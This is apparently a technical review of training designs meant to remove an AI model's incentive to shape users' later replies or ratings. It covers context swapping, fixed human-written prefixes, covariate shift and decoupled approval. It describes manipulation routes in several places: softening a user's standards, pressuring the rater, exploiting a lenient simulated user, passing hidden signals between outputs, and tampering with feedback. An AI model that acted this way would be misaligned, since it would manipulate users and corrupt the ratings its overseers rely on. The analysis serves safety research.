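Selection can favour far-sighted behaviour even when the program ranks each learner by its reward on a single step, because that reward already depends on the learner's previous move. Krueger and colleagues explain the effect using an example with five learners, selection after every step, and no gradient updates.

All five learners cooperate and earn 0. Then learner 1 switches to defecting and earns 1/2 because its previous move was cooperation, so the program copies learner 1 over learner 2. On the next step, learner 2 also defects after having cooperated and earns 1/2, while learner 1 defects after a defection and earns −1/2. The program replaces learner 1 with a copy of learner 2, which changes nothing because both defect. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 on the third step and the three cooperators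 earn 0, so the program starts replacing defectors with cooperators. By the sixth step, all five cooperate again.

Defecting raises a learner's reward once, then lowers that same learner's reward by 1/2 at every step, so the ranking favours a defector only briefly. Gradient updates push each learner towards defecting, but the outer loop can outweigh them when the population is large and copying is frequent.

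### Rotating the learners

Context swapping runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and rotates them in a fixed order, without changing the rewards, the updates or the selection rule. At each step, a learner acts in one copy, receives its reward there and moves to the next copy. When $N$ is larger than the interval $T$ between rounds of selection, the program ranks the learners again before any of them returns to a copy it has influenced.

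In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner's reward now depends on the previous move of another learner. Suppose a share $q$ of the learners always cooperate and the rest always defect. If the order is random, a learner arrives in a copy where the last move was cooperation with probability $q$. The average rewards are then

$$\text{cooperator: } q \cdot 0 + (1-q)(-1) = q - 1, \qquad \text{defector: } q \cdot \tfrac12 + (1-q)\left(-\tfrac12\right) = q - \tfrac12$$

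With swapping, a defector averages 1/2 more than a cooperator whatever the value of $q$. If nine learners in ten cooperate, for example, a cooperator averages −0.1 and a defector 0.4. Without swapping, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector −1/2, so swapping reverses the ranking.

Cooperating lowers a learner's current reward by 1/2 and raises the next reward by 1. Without swapping, the same learner gets both rewards, for a net gain of 1/2. With swapping, the learner still takes the loss, but its successor gets the gain. Krueger and colleagues also tested versions where cooperating leaves the current reward unchanged or raises it. If the current reward is unchanged, swapping gives cooperators and defectors the same average reward, so selection no longer favours either. Swapping can't discourage cooperation that raises the current reward.

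The table shows how many of the five learners in the earlier example defect at each step, with and without swapping.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners stay in place | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learners rotate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

When the learners rotate, learner 5 moves into the copy where learner 1 has just defected. It cooperates there and earns −1, so the program replaces it with a defector. Each defection now harms the next learner in that copy, and cooperators rank below defectors until none are left, which is the desired result in this test.

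In the full experiments, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time, although $N$ was well above $T$.

Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception, but the fixed order of the rotation may contribute, because each learner always follows the same neighbour. The calculation with $q$ assumes that cooperators are no more likely than defectors to follow a cooperator. Copying can break this assumption by placing two copies of the same cooperator next to each other. Suppose cooperators follow a cooperator with probability $a$, and defectors do so with probability $b$. Their average rewards are then $a - 1$ and $b - 1/2$, so cooperators earn more whenever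 $a - b$ exceeds 1/2. Learners that stay in place are the extreme case, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Chance may also contribute, since a few lucky rounds of copying can fill a population of 10 with cooperators, leaving no defectors for selection to favour.

### When an action is a clue to the past

An outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive because it measures results over a longer time than the updates do. But this doesn't explain why population-based training also failed the reinforcement-learning test with an interval of a single step, when its horizon was no longer than the learner's own. Krueger and colleagues proposed that this happens because a learner's present behaviour is correlated with the state its earlier behaviour produced. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its reward tends to be higher, and it is ranked as if its present action had produced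 a gain that came from the previous one.

They ran a control experiment for each explanation. To isolate the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward of the last $T$ steps. Learners then cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and trained single learners with Q-learning, again with a discount factor of zero. In this game, Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward for each of the two moves and usually plays the one with the higher average. It picks at random on 10% of steps, so it makes the less favoured move about 5% of the time.

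The reward table shows how this can go wrong. A learner that mostly cooperates will usually have cooperated on the previous step too, and one that mostly defects will usually have defected. The average rewards in each kind of period are as follows.

| Period | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Mostly cooperating | 0.45 | −0.05 |

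Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in both periods of defecting and periods of cooperating, but Q-learning pools the rewards from both. Most of its defections come from periods of defecting, where they earn −0.45, and most of its cooperation comes from periods of cooperating, where it earns −0.05. Cooperating can therefore look as good as defecting overall, an example of Simpson's paradox.

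The learner doesn't settle, because an occasional defection during a cooperative period earns a high reward and raises the average for defecting. It then switches to defecting, repeatedly earns −1/2, and returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07, and in the examples that Krueger and colleagues plot, the learners cooperated 80–90% of the time. In the runs that passed, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the top row of the table.

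Q-learning cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and in some of them it was still cooperating after 50,000 steps. Each learner had to start in the state that follows cooperation, with one made-up memory of defecting after a defection. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a myopic algorithm can fail without an outer loop, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

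With context swapping, no run ended up mostly cooperating. The previous move in each copy now belongs to another learner, so a learner's own move no longer indicates its state. The two averages therefore differ by the correct amount, 1/2.

REINFORCE avoids the mistake when it trains alone because it compares rewards for moves drawn from the same policy at about the same time, which keeps the comparison within one row of the table. Developers who pool ratings from many versions of a chatbot could make the same mistake as Q-learning. If a style of reply appears mostly in versions whose opening replies had already pleased the user, it will have high average ratings even if it is no better than other styles. Developers can avoid this by comparing replies given in the same context.

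### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested swapping in a simulated news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step a user arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts it at the top of the page. Users of the visitor's type then become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them, and they become more interested in that type of article. The network can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by ending up with an audience that is easier to predict.

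Because audiences in the simulation change under any recommender, the researchers tested whether selection increases the change. They trained 20 learners, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Selection improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, selection caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level it caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can act on the incentive.

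The population of 20 learners was large enough for swapping at an interval of 10, by the rule that $N$ should exceed $T$. But adding swapping to selection made no clear difference to the speed or size of the shift. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning.

Krueger and colleagues say swapping is unsuited to this environment. The 20 copies start with the same users but drift apart, so the best recommendation for a given type of user may differ from copy to copy. The network's input includes the user's type but not the copy, so after each swap it may have to predict the habits of users it has had little training on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies can also be in different states, but defecting earns 1/2 more in every state.

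How long the influence lasts may also matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, a move affects only the next reward. A change in an audience's loyalties can last hundreds of steps, and a learner returns to each copy every 20 steps, so it will repeatedly meet audiences it helped to shape. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, a learner can't return to a copy before the next round, but later rounds can still reward what it did. Krueger and colleagues did not test this possibility.

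For conversations, the failure is probably more informative than the successes, because a user's changed beliefs or standards can also last a long time.

### How strong is selection in practice?

Whether developers need context swapping depends on how strongly their outer loops select. The unit tests produced failures only with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying. The review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) cites a suggested population size of 20 to 40 learners, which lies between the smallest and middle sizes in the unit tests. Jaderberg and colleagues let each learner train long enough between rounds for gradient updates to have a real effect, whereas the interval in the unit tests could be as short as one step. Carlsmith notes that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details.

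The outer loop can also favor short-term gains. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), population-based training is greedy in this way, which can lower later performance. A good hand-made schedule often keeps the learning rate high for much of training, but population-based training tends to cut it sooner because learners with lower rates perform better at the time. By the same logic, it would reward influence that improves results before the next comparison and could miss influence that improves them much later.

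Other outer loops aim for far-sighted behaviour. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) describes agents that adjust their own discount factor during training. In its toy problem, the agents started with a discount factor of 0.95, and standard methods lowered it until they acted myopically and failed the task. After the researchers corrected how the outer loop estimated future rewards, the agents set the discount factor well enough to solve the task. Developers who rely on a discount factor of zero for safety should therefore exclude it from automatic tuning. Context swapping would help less if the discount factor changed, because a learner credited with later rewards would still train on them.

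### One conversation, many authors

In a conversation, swapping would have a different learner write the reply at each turn. With 12 learners and 12 parallel conversations, learner 1 would write the first reply in conversation 1, the second reply in conversation 2, and so on, and each learner would keep the ratings of its own replies. No learner would write twice in a conversation of 12 turns or fewer. In the cover-letter example, this would hide the incentive to soften but not the incentive to press. Like a credit reset, it would also hide the incentive for good influence, such as asking a useful question that improves the next reply.

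Nobody appears to have published a test of context swapping on a language model in conversation. If each reply already gets credit only for its own rating, swapping doesn't change how the gradient update assigns credit, so it would mainly help in comparing candidates. Suppose a company gives each version of a chatbot its own group of users and keeps the version with the best ratings over several weeks. This selection is an outer loop with a long horizon, and swapping would spread the effects of each version's earlier replies across all the others. But the company could then no longer measure how well a version handles a whole conversation, which is often what it wants to know, and it would have to run many learners at once.

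Swapping also assumes that the environments are interchangeable. The copies in the news simulation began the same, whereas two conversations differ in user and subject from the start. But a language model can adjust its reply to the whole conversation, which the small recommender network could not do, so divergence between environments may do less harm in chat. Training still differs from later use, when one model has to continue conversations that it started itself.

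A related assumption is that one copy doesn't affect another, which often fails when people provide the ratings. If the same person rates replies in several conversations, a learner that lowers her standards in one will benefit when it meets her in another, however quickly it moves between them. A reward model fitted to everyone's ratings has a similar effect, because a change in one person's ratings can alter the scores in every conversation.

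The learners also need to differ. Developers often start candidates from the same base model, so the candidates may behave almost identically. Suppose one learner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 52% of the time and another 50%. With swapping and a random order, both benefit equally from the cooperation of others, and the learner that cooperates more scores only 0.01 lower on average. Noise in the ratings could easily hide that difference. Swapping would then remove the reward for influencing users but do little to reduce the influence itself.

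If the learners are exact copies, swapping doesn't remove the incentive for long-term influence, because the learner that takes over a context follows the same policy and the gain still goes to that policy. A developer who compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors, each swapping only among themselves, will find averages of 0 and −1/2 and choose the cooperators. Swapping reverses the ranking within a mixed group, but selection between groups can restore the incentive. To prevent this, developers would have to mix the candidates they want to compare in the same set of conversations.

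Language models could also respond to one another, unlike the unit-test learners, which saw nothing of what had happened before. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against a varied pool of simple opponents, and the agents learned to infer from play which opponent they faced and to adapt. New agents trained against these adaptive agents learned to extort them by playing so that adapting meant giving in. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

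Separately trained learners can therefore come to cooperate if they can read the history of their interactions, which a conversation provides. Swapped learners have less opportunity to cooperate, because each writes one reply and moves on, whereas those agents influenced each other repeatedly within an episode. In a fixed rotation, though, each learner always follows the same neighbour and might learn to recognise its style. Assigning learners to conversations at random after each turn would remove this regularity without requiring more learners.

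## What do fixed human-written prefixes remove, and what does the model then fail to learn?

Training on fixed human-written prefixes keeps a model's replies out of its training contexts altogether. This design is simpler than context swapping, which leaves the replies in the conversation and passes their effects on to another learner. Before training, people write both sides of a collection of conversations and cut each one off just after a user message. During training, the program draws one of these prefixes, the model writes the next reply, and a rater or reward model scores it. The program then updates the model, discards the reply and draws another prefix from the same collection, which never changes.

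Each conversation provides one prefix ending at each user message, so the model still practises later replies, such as the second or fifth. But unlike Sparrow, it never continues a conversation containing its own earlier replies.

### What fixing the text removes

With fixed prefixes, as in the training by Bai and colleagues, the probability $D(c)$ of drawing a context $c$ doesn't depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the update follows the whole gradient. Even with a better optimiser or a longer horizon, training wouldn't reward cross-turn influence, because the training data contains none.

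Fixed prefixes also block the outer loops that undid myopic training in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Every learner in a population answers the same prefixes, so a learner that makes its users easier to please gets no easier contexts than the others, and ranking learners by training ratings can't favour it for doing so. This protection ends with the training run, though, because comparing finished models by their ratings from live users covers whole conversations again.

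In the cover-letter example, suppose a person wrote a plain draft as the first reply in every two-turn prefix. The model's own first replies earn the same ratings as before, so pressing still ranks first, but none of them leads to a second turn. Its second replies always go to a user who has read the plain draft, and their ratings average 0.5. No rating of 0.9 from a softened user appears in the data.

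When the trained model is used, it presses the user in its first reply, then has to write a second for someone who has a poor draft and has just been pressured. None of its training prefixes contained this situation. The example has so far assumed that second replies are worth 0.5 after pressing. If the unfamiliar situation lowers that to 0.4, the conversation's total by the user's original standard falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

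As with context swapping, a rater can still carry the effect of one reply into the next, even though no prefix changes.

### Prefixes logged from an earlier model

Logs of conversations between users and an earlier model are usually easier to get than conversations that people write from scratch. Training on either keeps the contexts fixed, and the update still follows the whole gradient. But a user in a log wrote her second message after reading the earlier model's first reply, so if that reply softened her, her second message reflects it.

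Suppose the earlier model softened a quarter of its users. Second replies to the logged prefixes then average

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

and the new model spends a quarter of its second-turn practice learning what pleases softened people. It gets no credit for softening anyone. But if it descends from the earlier model, it may open conversations in a similar way, and its second replies will then suit the users it produces.

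Filtering can make this much worse. A developer might keep only the logs in which the user rated the second reply above 0.7, assuming these are the good conversations. If individual ratings stay within 0.1 of their averages, every remaining log contains a softened user.

People who write both sides of a conversation can also include flattery, perhaps by imitating a chatbot they use. But what they write doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the design relies on this.

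Any fixed collection goes stale as users bring new questions, so developers have a reason to refresh it between training rounds. If people write the new prefixes, little changes. If the new prefixes come from the current model's conversations with users, the parameters of one round determine the contexts of the next:

$$\theta_1 \to D_2 \to \theta_2 \to D_3 \to \dots$$

Within a round, the update still can't reward an answer for its effect on later contexts. Across rounds, the model's earlier answers again shape its later training contexts, with a one-round delay. Whether training rewards this influence depends on what the developers compare. Suppose they train several candidates, refresh each candidate's prefixes from its own conversations, and keep the candidate with the best ratings in the following round. This creates an outer loop like population-based training, which favors a candidate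 that left its users easier to please. Pooling the refreshed prefixes and giving every candidate the same mixture would remove most of that advantage, for the same reason that context swapping works within a mixed group.

### Why small errors add up

Covariate shift is a difference between the contexts a model trained on and those it receives in use. The first turn of a conversation has little covariate shift if the first user messages in training resemble real ones, because the model hasn't written anything yet. From the second turn on, the context includes earlier replies, which a person wrote in training but the model writes in use.

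Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed the same problem for programs that learn to copy an expert, such as a driver in a racing game. They measure the chance $\epsilon$ that the learner departs from the expert in situations the expert got into, and they cite an earlier bound on the total cost $J$ over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1:

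$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square comes from what happens after the first mistake. Let $e_i$ be the model's chance of a bad reply at turn $i$ when everything before it looks like the training data, and let $e$ be the average of these rates over the $T$ turns. Until the model makes a mistake, its contexts resemble the ones it trained on, so the rates $e_i$ apply. After a mistake it is in a context of a kind it never trained on, and the training error gives no information about how it will do there. In the worst case, every later reply is bad as well. A first mistake at turn $i$ then spoils that turn and all the turns after it, $T-i+1$ in total, so

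$$\text{expected bad replies} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i\,(T-i+1)$$

If the rate is the same at every turn, the sum is $eT(T+1)/2$. If all the mistakes fall on the first turn, then $e_1 = Te$, each mistake affects all $T$ turns, and the sum reaches its maximum, $T^2e$. A model that recovers immediately makes only $Te$ bad replies on average.

The table works this out for an error rate of 0.02, for conversations of 10 and 20 turns.

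| What happens after a mistake | Bad replies in 10 turns | Bad replies in 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Model recovers at once | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model never recovers, same rate at every turn | 1.04 | 3.7 |
| Model never recovers, all mistakes on the first turn (the bound) | 2 | 8 |

A model that fails on 2% of human-written prefixes could fail on a tenth of its replies in a real ten-turn conversation, or a fifth in the worst case. Ross and colleagues also give an exact formula for a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. For ten items and a 2% error rate, the formula gives 0.98 mistakes.

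*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the upper bound as the smaller of $T$ and $\epsilon T^2$, since a learner can't fail on more than all $T$ steps. At an error rate $\epsilon$ of 0.02, the two are equal at 50 turns, so the bound is uninformative for conversations of that length or longer.

Mistakes in real conversations usually do less harm than in the worst case, because users notice them and object. For this case, a second theorem by Ross and colleagues bounds the extra cost by $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is measured in the contexts the learner itself produces and $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a model misreads the job title in a cover letter and the user corrects it, the mistake affects only one turn, so $u$ is about 1 and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the user has already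 sent the letter, no later reply can repair the damage.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the learner's own contexts. The first round trains on the expert's runs. In each later round, the learner runs, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner got into, and training continues on all the data so far. For a chatbot, this would mean letting the model hold conversations and having people write the reply they would have given at each turn. DAgger did better than earlier approaches in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It can't help everywhere, because $u$ may be as large as $T$ if mistakes are unrecoverable, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that being able to query the expert doesn't improve the worst case.

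DAgger's first round trains on a fixed human-written collection, and every later round trains on contexts that the learner's earlier behaviour produced. It therefore corrects covariate shift by reintroducing the dependence that fixed prefixes were meant to remove. This does no harm in DAgger because the learner only copies an expert, whereas RLHF trains the model to raise a rating.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, carried the bound over to reinforcement learning on dialogue. They compare the expected total reward of the trained policy with that of the policy that produced the logged histories, over a conversation of $T$ turns:

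$$\text{gap in expected total reward} \;\le\; R\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,(T-t+1)$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward per turn, $d_t$ is the total difference between the two policies' reply probabilities at turn $t$, and the weights are again the number of turns left. The bound limits how far the two policies' results can differ in either direction, and Wang and colleagues rely on it rather heavily when they conclude that training on fixed histories severely degrades dialogue. But training is meant to make the model's replies different from the logged ones, so a large $d_t$ may simply mean that the replies got better.

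The bound suggests a tradeoff, because a model's replies probably differ more from a person's than from its predecessor's. Human-written prefixes carry the least influence from any model, but they may also be the furthest from the contexts the model will encounter.

### Measuring the shift turn by turn

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the source of the conversation histories matters. Its method, REFUEL, builds training conversations from the model's own replies.

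1. The program draws a first user message from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, and picks a conversation length of one to five turns and one turn within it.
2. The model in training, Llama-3-8B-it, writes the conversation together with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-it, which plays the user.
3. The program goes back to the chosen turn and keeps everything before it. The model writes a second reply there, and the conversation runs to its end again.
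4. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, $r$ and $r'$.

The update then fits the change in the two replies' probabilities to the difference in scores:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right) \;\approx\; r - r'$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. REFUEL therefore restores the model-shaped contexts and the credit for later turns that fixed prefixes exclude. In the cover-letter example, if the scores were the user's own recorded totals, softening would beat plain by 1.4 to 1.1. With $\eta = 1$, the odds of softening relative to plain would be multiplied by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. If a reward model applied the user's original standard instead, softening would lose by 0.1 and become less likely. REFUEL's reward model is outside the conversation, so its standard isn't softened. The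 experiment therefore shows how training on the model's own histories affects quality, but not whether it teaches the model to influence the user.

The baselines apply three older algorithms to histories from different sources. The baseline closest to fixed prefixes takes a logged history, samples new replies to the last user message and trains only on those replies. Another does the same with a history the current model has just produced with the simulated user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the original Llama-3-8B-it on 500 test prompts, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The table shows win rates at each turn for REBEL, one of the older algorithms, and for REFUEL after its second round.

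| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, logged histories, last reply only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, own histories, last reply only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, logged opening, own continuation, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, own histories, any turn | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

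The first two rows differ only in where the histories came from, and they behave as covariate shift predicts. The model trained on logged histories does better at turn 1, where there is no history to shift, but its win rate then falls below 50%. By turn 5 the model trained on its own histories leads by 9.4 points. Its lead at turn 5 is 3.6 points with each of the other two algorithms, DPO and RLOO. A win rate from 500 prompts has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of 3.6 could be chance, though the same model leads with all three algorithms.

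Gao and colleagues go further and claim that histories the model generates itself consistently work better than logged ones, but their results are more mixed. The second and third rows of the table have nearly the same average, and with RLOO the version that starts from logged openings and trains on any turn scores higher, 50.2 to 48.0. REFUEL's lead can't be attributed to the histories alone, because REFUEL also credits replies for what happens later.

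The logged histories came from a reference model. The shift from human-written ones might be larger, and REFUEL's experiments don't measure it.

### Models that can't take "try again" for an answer

Some of what the model fails to learn is visible in its answers. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning to answer a question in one attempt. When a model answered wrongly, they told it to try again, for up to five attempts. In about 70% of the cases where it never got the answer right, all five answers were identical.

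They also compared publicly available models before and after this kind of training and measured what share of their answers were new. The share fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts.

| Model size (parameters) | Training algorithm | New answers before | New answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
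| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$ and ignores the feedback, the chance that two attempts agree is $\sum_y q(y)^2$. This chance is 0.2 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over five answers, and 0.82 for one that puts 0.9 on one answer and 0.1 on another. Training on single attempts pushes a model towards the second case, and the model never learns to use a failed attempt because no training context contains one.

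As a remedy, Liu and colleagues put the model's own failed attempts into the context, each followed by a generic "try again", and train over several attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, the five-attempt success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 79.7% with single-attempt training to 88.5% with multi-attempt training, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 85.1% to 93.0%. The largest gain was 14%. Training with ten attempts brought no significant gain over training with five. Liu and colleagues trained only small models, and they leave open whether larger ones need the same treatment.

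This evidence comes from training on first replies only, so it overstates the problem for a good collection of multi-turn prefixes. People could write conversations in which the assistant answers wrongly and the user asks for another attempt, and the model would probably learn something about revising from them. But the wrong answers would be people's mistakes, not the model's. The model assigns high probability to its own wrong answers, which makes them the hardest for it to abandon and the hardest for human writers to supply.

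### Fixed histories against the model's own in 2026

Recent models still perform worse because of their own earlier replies, but less uniformly than the theory might suggest. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 627 tasks, with each task's information presented either all at once or in pieces over several turns. When the information came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by between 0.137, for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 0.224, for Qwen3-14B. When they replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", the average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average drop.

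That small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks that are simply right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped with function calls (+0.223) and hurt programming (−0.133), where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the benefit doesn't come from a shorter context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes how earlier replies cause errors in mathematics problems, where the model invents a detail in an early turn, carries it through several replies and ends with a wrong answer.

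*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, compares the model's own histories with fixed ones written by GPT-5.5, which is closer to using good human-written prefixes than replacing replies with blanks. On one kind of task, strong fixed replies helped because they restated the user's requirements, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed those replies. On another, models usually improved under any fixed history, with or without the assistant's side, which suggests that their own replies caused the errors. A weaker fixed history gave little benefit and sometimes brought the errors back. These results suggest that if skilled people write the assistant's turns in training, the ratings will overstate how well the model performs in use, where it has to follow its own replies.

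Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly by training Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, on mathematics tutoring and document editing. They scored the editing by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Editing score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Own histories, prompted simulated user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
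| Own histories, fine-tuned simulated user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

In mathematics, training on the model's own histories helped, although the score of 89.3 varied by 3.4 points between runs. In editing, training on its own histories with a simulated user that followed only a written prompt left the model worse than no training. Wang and colleagues blame the simulated user, another small language model that could see the correct result. It tended to accept bad edits and give away the answer too early. Because the reward depended only on the final text, the model benefited from any earlier turn that got the simulated user to reveal more of the answer. Training on fixed histories couldn't have taught the model this cross-turn influence.

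Fine-tuning the simulated user made it less permissive and brought editing back to 34.6, which is within the noise of the result for fixed histories. Wang and colleagues describe this step as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but they tuned it on conversations from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B. The step removed a weakness they had noticed, but the model's replies can still change what the simulated user writes next, and a stronger model may exploit another weakness.

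### Own replies without a user to influence

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by fixing only the user's side of the conversation in advance and letting the model write its own. The "try again" training works this way, as does the second experiment of Gao and colleagues, which takes the user's questions from a dataset and keeps them the same whatever the model answers. In that experiment, REBEL scored 3.0 points higher on UltraInteract with the model's own histories than with logged ones, but only 0.6 points higher on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, where win rates were around 80%. REFUEL again did best on both, with 79.6% and 82.8%.

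Another option is to train on the model's own contexts without ratings. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first fine-tuned models on fixed conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing information until the user has provided all of it. The models then waited too long, which Chen and colleagues attributed to training on text the model hadn't written. In a second stage, the model wrote its own intermediate replies to fixed user messages. Training applied only to the final answer, which it moved towards the one the model would give if all the information came in a single message. In mathematics, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

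*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the intermediate replies. The model keeps the whole conversation in context, and each update moves a reply towards what the model would probably have written if its own earlier replies had been deleted. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, accuracy on tasks delivered in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, and accuracy on complete prompts changed by at most 2.3 points on any task. Neither method gives the model a score that it could raise by changing a user. Both have limited room to improve the model, because they teach it to do over several turns what it can already do in one.

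The table sets out what each kind of context does to the link between a reply and later training contexts.

| Who writes the assistant's earlier turns | Who writes the user's turns | Can a reply change later training contexts? | Likeness to contexts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before training | People, before training | No | Lowest |
| An earlier model | That model's users | Only the earlier model's replies could | Higher if the models are similar |
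| The model in training | People, before training | Yes, through its own text | Right on the assistant's side only |
| The model in training | Users or simulated users who respond | Yes, through its own text and the user's | Highest, if the users are realistic |

Even when the user's messages are fixed, the model's earlier replies can still affect its later ones. In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, which involved no user, the first output carried a hidden signal that the second one used. A design that credits earlier replies for later scores can reward such signals. Earlier replies can also soften up a rater who reads the whole conversation before scoring it, even though they can't change what the user writes.

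The scripted user messages also stop making sense once the model's answers differ from those in the script. If the model asks which job the cover letter is for, the next user message may be "make it shorter", and the model learns that users don't answer its questions.

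## Can decoupled approval stop a model from tampering with the rating of its own answer?

Under credit resets, context swapping and fixed prefixes, a reply that pressures the rater still scores highest, because it raises its own rating within the same turn. Of the four designs, only decoupled approval targets this route. The model samples two replies independently from the same context. One enters the conversation, and the rater scores the other, so any influence the first reply has on the rater affects the second reply's score.

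Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed decoupled approval at DeepMind for agents in simulated worlds (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). They proved that tampering gains such an agent nothing on average if the tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, but replies to people can easily break that condition.

### Feedback that the learner can corrupt

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each action. In this model the reward always reaches the learner intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, dropped that assumption and called the result a corrupt feedback MDP. At each step the learner takes an action $a$ in state $x$ and also submits a query $k$ to its supervisor. The supervisor's true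 answer is $\delta(x,k)$, but the learner receives

$$\tilde d = c\big(x',\, k,\, \delta(x,k)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the state after the action and $c$ is the corruption function. The action changes the state, and the state can change the feedback on its way to the learner.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a personal assistant. The state includes the user's state of mind, and the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they held before any manipulation. The corruption function is the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports. The same standard determines a reply's worth in the cover-letter example. The assistant never observes the true reward, which is used only to evaluate the assistant.

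Uesato and colleagues use approval as the feedback. Each query is a possible action, and the supervisor answers with a score for how much they approve of it. Only the order of the scores has to be right. Like the overseer in MONA, the supervisor takes later consequences into account, so training can use a discount factor of zero.

No algorithm can learn under every kind of corruption. If the corruption replaces every answer with the same constant, for example, the feedback contains no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore limit their proofs to additive, query-independent corruption:

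$$c(x', k, d) = d + c_{x'}$$

The shift $c_{x'}$ may depend on the state the model's action led to, but not on which action the supervisor is scoring. For example, a button could add ten points to the next score, whichever action is being scored.

### Scoring one reply and sending another

In ordinary training with approval, the query is always the action just taken. A learner with a discount factor of zero then maximises

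$$\delta(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{x'} \mid x, a\right]$$

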